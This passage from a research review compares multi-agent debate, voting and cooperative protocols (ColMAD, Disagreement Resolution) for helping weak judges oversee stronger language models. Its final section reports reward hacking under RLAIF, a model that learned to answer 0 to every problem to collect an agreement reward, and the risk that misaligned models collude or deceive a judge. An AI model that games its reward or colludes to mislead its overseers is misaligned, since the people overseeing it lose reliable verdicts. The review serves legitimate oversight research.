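Suppose A, B and C discuss the chemistry question and all settle on the umbrella rule. If A began with the carboxylate and dropped it after seeing the other two answers, the cause may be conformity. If all three learned the rule from the same textbooks and none mentioned the carboxylate, the cause is correlated error.

Recording each model's first answer before it reads another's work helps to distinguish conformity from a shared mistake. Conformity calls for changes to the exchange, such as hiding how many models gave each answer, or training models to keep an answer until they find a flaw in it. These changes don't help with a shared mistake, which calls for a model with different training, a reference book or a tool that can check the chemistry.

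Both problems often occur together. If B and C start with the same mistake, discussion can lead the group to A's answer only if A resists conforming long enough to explain it.

### Diverse first answers and weighted confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose two repairs. They start from Choi and colleagues' answer-counting model.

Their first repair changes the answers that start a discussion. Instead of sampling five answers, they sample ten and keep the five that include the most distinct answers. Suppose that, for the arithmetic problem whose answer is −122, seven of the ten attempts give 142, two give −122 and one gives −244. Picking five at random would miss −122 about 22% of the time, while picking for variety always includes it. The repair doesn't change the update rule, so the discussion that follows is still a martingale.

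Variety can also make participants who merely count answers less likely to settle on the right one. If eight of the ten attempts are right and the other two give different wrong answers, a random five contains four right answers on average, but the varied five contains only three. Zhu and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success.

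The second repair drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. Each model reports a confidence from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the others give confident answers more weight. Take again the participant with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, who reads one answer from a peer with the same belief. Suppose that right answers come with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones with 0.3, and the participant adds that number instead of 1. The expected belief is then

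0.6 × 3.9/5.9 + 0.4 × 3/5.3 ≈ 0.397 + 0.226 = 0.623.

The average belief now rises with each exchange, which makes the process a submartingale. If right and wrong answers came with the same confidence, the average would stay at 0.6. If the confidences were swapped, as they might be for a popular misconception, it would fall to 0.577.

Zhu and colleagues train the models with reinforcement learning to curb their usual overconfidence. The reward for a stated confidence is logarithmic, like the judge's score in Michael and colleagues' debates, so a confident mistake carries a large penalty. The models are also rewarded for answering correctly after reading the others' answers and confidence.

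The following averages, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' results, cover six benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary discussion | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Discussion from diverse answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Discussion with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both repairs | 76.0% | 70.8% |

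Both repairs together beat the vote by about two points, but they use more calls. Five models that start from ten candidates and revise through round five make 30 calls, compared with five for the vote. The confidence results also come from models with extra training, while the vote uses the original models. A confidence-weighted vote among the trained models would show whether discussion adds any further improvement.

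There is little evidence that variety in the first answers itself drives the gains from discussion. Across 26,624 ordinary discussions, the correlation between the two was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety accounts for less than 1% of the variance in gain.

### Requiring agreement or taking a vote

A discussion also needs a rule for ending it. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules in groups of three Llama 3 8B copies with different expert personas. Three were consensus rules, which ended the discussion once enough members agreed on an answer, and four were voting rules, which had the members vote after three turns of discussion. Consensus scored 2.8 points higher on average on knowledge tests, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests.

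Voting's lead over consensus on reasoning varied widely by test. It was 26.4 points on MuSR (a set of murder mysteries), 13.1 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Consensus did better on the SQuAD questions that the text doesn't answer.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes several members check the same fact, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. But the rules also changed how long the groups talked, with consensus groups stopping after 1.42 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.38. Every vote also followed a discussion, so the experiment doesn't compare discussion with independent voting.

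In their further tests on StrategyQA, the default was for one member to propose an answer, which the others tended to polish. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every member first wrote its own draft, and by 7.4 points when the members also stopped exchanging messages and saw only each other's solutions from the previous turn. Telling members to be critical made their answers just as varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone wasn't enough to produce the larger gains. When members shared their reasoning but not their final answers, accuracy fell by 6.4 points.

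### When to overturn a majority

Another fix changes how the group counts its votes but keeps the discussion the same. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the model in the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits.

He and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, but the figure alone isn't enough to show that. If three independent models were each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the minority would be right in 25% of their splits. With four options, independent models seldom pick the same wrong one, so the figure would be about 10% if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen. Most of the tests had more than two options, so correlated errors probably played a part. Conformity may have contributed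 too, because the count came after the discussion.

Always siding with the minority would lower accuracy by 19.2 points. Overturning a majority improves accuracy only if the minority is right more than half the time in the cases selected. He and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each discussion, such as how often each side won endorsements, whether the minority kept its position and whether it raised new arguments. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning. The classifier estimates the chance that the minority is right and overturns the majority only when that chance exceeds a set threshold.

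The classifier made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy over all the questions by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the discussions and decided directly, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He and colleagues think GPT-4o shares the other models' blind spots. The classifier worked best on GSM8K, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, perhaps because a minority that finds an arithmetic error leaves clear traces in the transcript.

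The gain is probably somewhat inflated. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark, using the same predictions they report results on. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.08 points. The GSM8K questions also look unusual, since the majority was right on only 70.8% of them, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% in Wynn and colleagues' sample. The method also needs graded examples to train on. He and colleagues compare it with a vote taken after discussion, not with a matched number of independent answers.

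### Evidence on stronger models

A search found no 2026 study in which discussion among current frontier reasoning models beats a vote that uses the same amount of computation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) comes closest, but it tested open-weight models. With the same limit on computation, discussion did only slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Three independent answers to a question could help predict when discussion would be harmless, but not when it would be useful.

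Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether reasoning models conform as much as the small models they tested. In a preliminary run with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, copies of the model adopted the most common answer 95.4% of the time, the highest rate in their study. A model that reasons at length might judge another's argument better, but it also checks more of its own work, which leaves fewer errors for the others to correct.

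### Where discussion should help

Discussion most clearly beats a vote when the participants know different things. Suppose one of three suspects, X, Y or Z, committed a crime. One model has a document that clears X, another has a document that clears Y, and a third has neither. If each model guesses among the suspects it can't rule out, a vote picks Z half the time, with ties broken at random. If the first two models share their documents, the group picks Z every time. Models that never share their documents can't combine the two clues this way, however many of them vote.

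*Think More or Read More?* (2026) makes a similar point about models with a fixed token budget. If five models each have 7,500 tokens available after the question and other fixed text, and each writes a 1,000-token message, every model must spend 4,000 tokens reading the others' messages and has 3,500 left for its own reasoning. In a vote, each model can use all 7,500 to reason. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, voting does at least as well as discussion unless the others' messages raise the highest accuracy a model could reach with any amount of reasoning. The experiments above don't test this well, because they give every participant the same question and no private documents.

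The participants also need confidence that tracks whether they are right. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's discussions on GSM-Hard, copies of Qwen reported an average confidence of 97.9% and were right 56.1% of the time. Copies with right answers were only 2.4 points more confident than copies with wrong ones. In the example with weights 3 and 2, a gap that small would raise the expected belief from 0.6 to about 0.601.

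Finally, the other participants have to be able to check the reasons. This may be why discussion improved six of Wynn and colleagues' ten groups on GSM8K and none on CommonsenseQA, where an explanation often amounts to saying that one option sounds more natural. But a reason that is checkable in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. For example, a small model without a calculator may be unable to verify a product of two large numbers on GSM-Hard.

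## Cooperative protocols that help a weaker judge

The judge in AI debate must choose between arguments it couldn't have written, much like a small model that can't check a product of two large numbers. Two protocols use such a judge but keep the shared goal of multi-agent discussion. In ColMAD, two models with different answers each try to tell the judge whatever would help the judge decide. In Disagreement Resolution, the models try to settle their dispute before the judge rules. The papers that propose these protocols both report better verdicts than adversarial debate gives, but the protocols differ in whether the judge is meant to see a disagreement.

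### Winning, agreeing and informing

Chen, Niu and colleagues released ColMAD, short for collaborative multi-agent debate, in October 2025 and have since revised it. They argue for it by comparing debates in which the two models' goal is to win, to agree, or to inform the judge. In their mathematical model, an ideal judge starts with odds on each answer and, after each message, multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the message is if the answer is right than if it is wrong.

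Suppose the chemistry judge gives A's answer odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. If a model would mention the carboxylate 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong, hearing it mentioned multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 3, or 57%. But a debater that argues only to win will mention the carboxylate whether or not it takes part in the reaction, as long as it sounds convincing. The remark is then equally likely whether A is right or wrong, so the odds stay at 1 to 3.

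Economists call this situation cheap talk, because the debaters' messages affect the outcome only through the judge's response. It always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the debaters write things unrelated to the truth and the judge ignores them. Neither debater gains by changing what it writes, because the judge would ignore that too, and the judge has nothing to learn from reading. Chen and colleagues conclude that competition alone does not guarantee that the judge will do better than one who never reads the debate.

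They treat consensus-seeking as a filter that keeps only what both models accept. In the chemistry example, A and B agree that an OH group replaces the bromine but disagree about the carboxylate. The filter keeps the claim about the replacement, which the judge already knew, and drops the claims about the carboxylate. Removing part of a transcript can't add information, so an ideal judge does at least as well with the whole transcript, and better if the missing part would sometimes have changed the verdict.

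Under the third incentive, each model's utility is the information its message adds about the correct answer. Write R(X₀) for the error rate of an ideal judge who sees only the models' initial answers and reasons, X₀, and V for the judge's error rate under each incentive. Chen and colleagues then derive the ordering

V(inform) ≤ V(agree) ≤ V(win) = R(X₀).

### What the proofs take for granted

The ordering depends on how Chen and colleagues score each incentive. A game like this can have several equilibria, some informative and some not. They score competition at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and the other two incentives at the equilibria that are best for the judge. They acknowledge that competition can also be informative at its best equilibrium, and say their result is compatible with the experiments in which debate helped judges.

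Scoring all three at their worst would remove the advantage of informing. Suppose both models know the answer and always report the opposite. Anyone who knew this could recover the truth, so the messages carry full information and earn the highest possible utility under the definition. Rewarding information therefore does not by itself reward honesty. A judge who believes the models is wrong every time, and if the judge doesn't know whether they report the true answer or its opposite, no rule for reading the messages has a better worst case than ignoring them.

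The proof also assumes that the models' goal is to inform the judge. If they have that goal, an ideal judge can hardly be worse off for listening to them. But it is hard to train them to have it, because a trainer can't measure how much a message reveals about the correct answer without knowing that answer. Irving and colleagues raised the same objection to rewarding debaters for honesty. ColMAD currently relies on a prompt to get models to inform the judge. Chen and colleagues suggest training models on information gain as future work, which might be feasible on questions with an answer key.

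They also make a smaller mistake in claiming that any new information strictly lowers the ideal judge's error rate. If a judge is 90% sure of an answer and a message can only move that to 85% or 95%, the judge will give the same verdict either way, so the average error rate doesn't change.

### How ColMAD works

In ColMAD, both models first answer separately. If they agree, the protocol returns their answer and skips the discussion. If they disagree, each keeps its own side for several rounds and looks for points the other has missed. A judge then reads the transcript and decides.

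The prompt is less of a break with adversarial debate than the theory suggests. It tells each model to defend one answer while another debater defends the alternative. It also describes the task as "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness" and asks each model to do several things that a debater trying to win would avoid:

- Name two to four checks that would settle the question, and apply each one to both sides.
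- Quote the source. A program marks every quotation as verified or unverified by looking for an exact match.
- State the opponent's strongest correct point and either accept it or explain its limits.
- Admit one way in which its own argument could fail.
- End with a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.

On the chemistry question, B would still defend the umbrella rule, but it would also have to list "does the carboxylate attack first?" as a check, and it might concede that its case fails if the answer is yes.

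The quotations, self-audit and stated confidence add little. Removing all three lowered the score for one pair of models from 86.2 to 85.6. Most of ColMAD's effect must come from the general instruction to cooperate, from the other steps in the prompt, or from skipping the discussion when the models agree. Skipping explains some of ColMAD's lead over competitive debate, because the competing models debated every question. When Chen and colleagues let the competing models skip questions they agreed on, their scores rose but stayed below ColMAD's for every pair.

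### Error detection and the F2 score

The main tests use RealMistake, a collection of older language models' responses to three kinds of task: writing a mathematics problem that meets a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. The judge has to determine whether each response contains an error.

Chen and colleagues report an F2 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain errors) with recall R (the share of faulty responses that get flagged):

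F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The F2 score favours recall, so a detector with 60% precision and 80% recall scores 75, while one with 80% precision and 60% recall scores 63. The averages below are taken over the three tasks and ten runs. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair of models | Better single model | ColMAD | Seeking consensus | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
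| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

ColMAD beat consensus-seeking by 0.6 to 2.6 points in every row and beat competition by at least 12. It also beat the better single model by 2 to 3 points in every row except the third. GPT-4o-mini was paired there with Mistral Small, which scores only 62.4 alone. Chen and colleagues write that the gain "shrinks" with a much weaker partner, but in this pairing ColMAD scored 1.5 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

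The F2 score has a more serious problem on this test. About 62% of the responses contain an error, so a detector that flags every response has perfect recall and scores about 89, higher than anything in the table. A higher F2 may therefore mean only that the judge flags more responses.

Chen and colleagues also publish an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, for single runs. The two scores together determine how many responses each method flagged. On the 140 mathematics problems, 87 of which had errors, GPT-4o-mini and Llama produced these results:

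| Method | Flagged | Errors caught, of 87 | Sound responses passed, of 53 | Correct verdicts, of 140 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 129 | 85 | 9 | 94 | 89.1 |
| ColMAD | 135 | 87 | 5 | 92 | 90.1 |
| Seeking consensus | 134 | 86 | 5 | 91 | 89.2 |
| Competing | 84 | 56 | 25 | 81 | 64.8 |
| Flagging everything | 140 | 87 | 0 | 87 | 89.1 |

On this task, ColMAD's F2 was one point higher than that of GPT-4o-mini alone, although it got two fewer verdicts right. On the answerability task, ColMAD got 89 verdicts right and GPT-4o-mini got 82, but flagging every response would have got 87 right. Competitive debate was less accurate than ColMAD on both tasks, but its very low F2 is largely due to the judge letting more responses pass, many of them correctly.

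The matched-budget comparison has the same weakness because it also uses F2 scores. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD outscored a vote over many separate answers at about 14,700 tokens per question, and a vote over both models' answers levelled off at an F2 score of about 82, even with 28 calls.

Tests that measure accuracy directly are less favourable to ColMAD. On grade-school mathematics with sixteen calls per question, a pair of small models scored 90.6% with ColMAD, and the better of the two scored 90.8% alone. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, ColMAD solved six and the better single model solved four. Competitive debate did much worse on both, scoring 56.4% on the first and solving one problem on the second. For these prompted models, the evidence that cooperation beats competition is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that ColMAD beats one good model is much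 weaker.

Most of these tests also have no weaker judge, because one of the debaters does the judging. In the one exception, Mistral 7B judged two copies of GPT-4o-mini. ColMAD scored 74.4 and competitive debate 53.2, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.2, so the judge would have done better to accept one copy's answer without any discussion. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result to using two copies of one model, which can add little to each other's answers. But the same pair scored 80.9 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so the weaker judge also lowered the score by 6.5 points.

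### Settling the dispute before the judge rules

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, make the judge's task easier in a different way. They take their model from mediation, in which a third party helps people resolve a dispute themselves and doesn't rule on who is right. Two strong models, which they call consultants, first answer a question separately. If their answers differ, the consultants go through up to five turns of the following steps:

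1. Each reads the other's reasoning and looks for the crux of the disagreement.
2. Each updates its belief about which answer is correct.
3. Each retains its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
4. If the answers now match, the exchange stops.

The judge then gives a final answer. If the consultants agree, it checks whether their reasoning is sound. If they still disagree, it picks the stronger case.

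In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to choose the option that gives the intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the correct option is 3/7. GPT-4o first chose 6 after finding 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7 and doesn't involve a 6. Claude Sonnet 4 first chose 3/7.

| Turn | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
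|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6 | 3/7 |
| 1 | 3/7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

In turn 1, Claude and GPT-4o each found the other convincing and they swapped answers. In turn 2, they swapped back. Their disagreement depended on whether 3 × 7 + 3 obeys the rules, and in turn 3 Claude pointed out that it doesn't. By then GPT-4o was already switching, without having read that objection. The consultants reached the right answer, but they seem to have been deferring to each other more than narrowing their dispute.

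The prompt may be part of the problem. Each consultant is told to list every concrete conflict and say who has the stronger argument on each, but it isn't asked which conflict would settle the question or what evidence would change its answer.

### Double crux

Jiang and colleagues credit the idea to "double crux", a technique for conversations between people. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, described it in 2016. Suppose you believe A and your partner doesn't. The two of you look for a statement B that you believe and your partner doesn't, where you would give up A if B turned out to be false and your partner would accept A if B turned out to be true.

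In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. B is closer to something the two people could observe. Finding B is progress because they now agree on what would settle the argument. If B is still too vague, they can look for a claim C that their views on B depend on.

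The procedure asks the pair to define their terms, then to list their own cruxes separately before comparing them. Each person next imagines a possible crux, B, being settled either way and checks whether their view of the disputed claim, A, would change. This check catches people who name a respectable reason that isn't their actual one, but the consultants in Disagreement Resolution skip it.

CFAR's prerequisites for double crux include good faith, humility, curiosity and a belief that the question has an answer. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that people with these virtues don't need the technique. His main objection is that double cruxes are rare where reasonable people differ. One person's crux may not matter to the other, or both people may accept the same considerations but weigh them differently.

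Suppose your belief rests on six independent pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in its favour. Starting from even odds, you reach 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If your partner refutes one piece, you are still at 32 to 1, or 97%, so none of the six is a crux. CFAR anticipated such cases and suggested that people with, say, eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, should say so and carry on as best they can.

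Lewis's objection is weaker for exam questions. The chemistry problem has a clean double crux in the carboxylate, and "Make 24" has one in the rule about using every number. The objection matters more for questions like whether a drug is worth its side effects, which Jiang and colleagues' tests don't cover. Obfuscated arguments have the opposite problem, because every step is a crux and neither side can tell which one is false.

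### 620 contested questions

Jiang and colleagues used two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate subjects), and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields. The researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right.

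Each consultant defended its first answer for five rounds in the debates and wrote five rounds of argument in double consultancy. The table gives the judges' average accuracy across the three tests, alongside the accuracy of the stronger consultant's first answers.

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
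| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and test. Eight of the wins were statistically significant, and neither of the two losses was.

Most of the gap between debate's 49.2% and the judge's 19.6% comes from how the questions were selected. One of the two consultants is always right, so a judge who picks between them at random scores 50%. These judges did no better than that after five rounds of debate. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini was right in only about a third of debates, so the arguments misled it.

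Letting the sides reply to each other seems to have made judges less accurate. They did worse with debate than with double consultancy in 8 of the 12 combinations. Earlier experiments had found that replies added little, but not that they reduced accuracy on average. A weak judge may lose track of a long debate about graduate-level physics, and Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that exchanges over several turns may be hard to follow.

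Overall, Disagreement Resolution falls 2.5 points short of the simplest alternative, which is to trust the stronger consultant. It is 2.7 points ahead with GLM and Kimi, mainly because of GPQA, but nearly 8 points behind with GPT-4o and Claude. However, an overseer needs some questions with known answers to find out which consultant is stronger.

Jiang and colleagues removed this advantage in a further test by dropping questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time, so that trusting either one was no better than a coin toss. Averaged over their 12 combinations, Disagreement Resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the consultants learn something from each other's reasons. The benefit isn't universal, since on Humanity's Last Exam GPT-4o and Claude settled on the right answer only about 35% of the time, which is worse than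 a coin toss.

All these figures cover only questions on which the consultants disagreed and one of them was right. If both consultants make the same mistake at the start, they have no disagreement to resolve. Jiang and colleagues' filter removes those questions from the test, but an overseer would still meet them in practice.

### Agreement traps

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for an exchange that ends with both consultants on the wrong answer. This happens when the consultant who was right switches answers and the one who was wrong does not. If only the consultant who was wrong switches, they reach a true consensus. If both switch or neither does, they still disagree and go on to another turn.

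The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. Combining its scores with the number of questions in each test shows that GPT-4o and Claude fell into an agreement trap on about 40% of their questions, and GLM and Kimi on about 30%.

Jiang and colleagues present this as a strength. They prove that when consultants nearly always agree, the result hardly depends on the judge's ability, so a very weak judge is enough. But the same result would follow if nobody consulted the judge. They describe the judge's role as verifying a consensus, but the judge does little verifying, since it accepts 99.7% of what it receives when a third or more of it is wrong.

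The judge had little chance to do better. Its instructions give each consultant's latest answer and reasoning, and state whether the two agree. By that point, both consultants are arguing for the same answer, and neither defends the one they dropped. In the chemistry example, if A gives in, the judge gets two tidy explanations of the umbrella rule. This is the filter in Chen and colleagues' argument against consensus-seeking. One repair would be to show the judge the best case for the abandoned answer. ColMAD does something similar by keeping both sides in the transcript.

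The hope that a weak judge can rule on a crux has barely been tested. Only 12 disagreements remained for the judge, too few to show whether the consultants had reduced a hard question to a simple one.

### Who gives way, and how confidently

How often a consultant falls into a trap depends on whether it switches answers more readily when it is wrong than when it is right. Jiang and colleagues report how often each consultant switched or kept its answer in both cases, and these figures give the following rates per turn.

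| Consultant | Dropped its answer when right | Dropped its answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o gave way nearly every time, whether or not it was right, which is the same conformity that undermines ordinary discussion. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on Claude, which was only slightly more likely to drop a wrong answer than a right one. Kimi was best at dropping wrong answers while keeping right ones, and GLM did this to some extent. This difference probably explains why the second pair did so much better.

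Prompting didn't help much. Jiang and colleagues told consultants on GPQA to resist or seek agreement, and separately had them choose the most persuasive of several drafts. Accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 71.4%.

They expect Disagreement Resolution to work when the consultants are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration with the Brier score, β, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. They prove that the consultants reach a true consensus with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the worse of the two consultants' scores. This bound is above 50% only when β is below 0.0625.

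No consultant in the experiment could have met that condition. Consultants stated their confidence as high, medium or low, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Even a perfect consultant, with high confidence whenever it was right and low confidence whenever it was wrong, would be off by 0.25 each time and score 0.0625. The theorem therefore does not apply to these experiments, although it may still identify the right quality to look for.

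Jiang and colleagues also report that consultants were well calibrated when they switched to or kept the correct answer (β of about 0.1) and badly calibrated when they ended up wrong (about 0.5). A model that always claims high confidence would score nearly the same, with 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM scored about 0.07 and 0.54. The scores mostly reflect the consultants' confidence in whatever they answered.

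### Stronger judges and honest consultants

Disagreement Resolution loses its advantage over debate when the judge improves. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three by how well they did alone on each test. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge, but trailed by 3.7 points with the middle judge and 2.8 with the strongest. A better judge can improve the results of a debate, but not those of a consensus it accepts anyway.

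Debate sometimes helps weak judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models on an AI judge's verdicts, an extra round of debate helped a weaker judge more than a stronger one. The judges in both cooperative experiments were also models, and people may use arguments differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that contrast in its title. If the finding holds up, a chance-level result from Gemma 3 4B is weak evidence of how a first-year chemistry student would judge the same debate.

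Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants in their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, follow instructions and reason reliably. The protocol seems more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is, though they say the two are similarly vulnerable. In debate, the judge always hears the case against a lie because the honest debater can't concede. But an honest consultant can be persuaded to give up a right answer, as GPT-4o did 86% of the time when its partner was merely mistaken. A partner trying to deceive it would only need to keep defending its wrong answer.

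## How debate and cooperation fare with dishonest or reward-trained models

Disagreement Resolution assumes that the consultants follow instructions, and ColMAD relies on prompts to get its models to inform the judge. Defenders of adversarial debate reply that an instruction works only while a model has no stronger incentive to do something else. A zero-sum reward gives each model an incentive to expose the other's errors, even if neither cares about the truth. In the chemistry example, if A mentions the carboxylate step only because it was prompted to be honest, A may stop once training rewards something else.

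This reply claims that models without opposed rewards may settle on a falsehood, and that models trained to win will expose falsehoods. Experiments from 2026 test the second claim fairly directly. The evidence on the first comes mostly from studies of models' shared errors and of training that rewards agreement.

### Shared blind spots and shared interests

Two honest models can agree on a falsehood because they learned it from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. If that trend continues, each new generation of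 models will be worse at catching errors made by models of the same generation.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of the lone right answers were probably lucky guesses, but in many cases a model with the right answer was available to object. Whether it would object depends on whether the protocol gives it a reason to.

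An adversarial reward gives B a reason to look for errors in A's answer, but it can't supply knowledge that B lacks. If B has never learned about the carboxylate, it will miss that error. Shared blind spots are therefore a problem for both debate and cooperation. When the second model finds no error, a cooperative model will probably endorse the answer, which makes the judge more confident in it, while an opponent will attack something else.

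Models could also agree because they have a common interest in misleading the judge. A cooperative protocol gives neither model a reason to expose the other. Debate rewards a model for doing so, but the reward matters only if the model is trying to win. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers concede that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest, and that already misaligned models could collude. They recommend starting debate training while the models are still too well behaved to collude, and only later using full debates to check a deployed model's work.

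### Paying models to agree

A shared reward for agreement makes a common mistake more likely. In the chemistry example, 29 of model B's 40 attempts gave the wrong answer. If a trainer gives B a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches that of another copy of B, the wrong answer gets 0.725 on average and the right one gets 0.275. Training then makes the wrong answer more common, which raises its average reward further. A reward for correctness would instead give 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the right one.

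Researchers have studied rewards for agreement mostly with a single model, which they reward for matching the majority of its own attempts. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that the majority answer is wrong on a sharply larger share of questions as difficulty rises. Rewarding agreement is therefore least safe on hard questions, where people most need help with supervision.

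*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the most extreme failure. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, learned to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. All its attempts gave the same answer, so it received the full reward.

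Some experiments ended differently. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that training on majority votes largely resembles training on true answers, because the two rewards are the same whenever the majority is right. The damage appeared when the majority was wrong. The gap between the majority-vote reward and real accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in a model trained on true answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on 32 problems, almost all of which had a wrong majority answer at the start. By the end, the model's majority answers to those problems were all wrong, yet its performance on other tests improved.

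Rewarding a model when its attempts agree doesn't always ruin it, but it does entrench the mistakes those attempts share. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of training can help at first and collapse later. These findings are not evidence against simply prompting models to cooperate, or against rewarding them for informing the judge, which would reward disagreement when it is useful.

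### Training a critic against a weaker judge

The best test of the competitive approach is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) replaces the human raters of RLHF with an AI judge. Reward hacking means that a model learns to exploit errors in its reward, so the reward rises while the work gets no better or gets worse.

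A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acted as both generator and critic. As the generator, it solved a competition mathematics problem, and as the critic, it read the solution and argued against it. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze during training. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the generator, the generator received *r* = 0.75 and the critic received 1 − *r* = 0.25. Arnesen and colleagues had also trained debaters, but they assigned each one an answer, whereas this generator always defended its own.

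The judge never saw the true answers. The researchers used them only to measure results and to reward a third version of the model during training, which served as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% | Holds for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

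The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only reward and the true-answer reward. That gain is only two percentage points, and the researchers put more emphasis on what happened after the peak. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't stop at the right moment. A method whose accuracy stays near its peak is more useful to them than the peak figures suggest.

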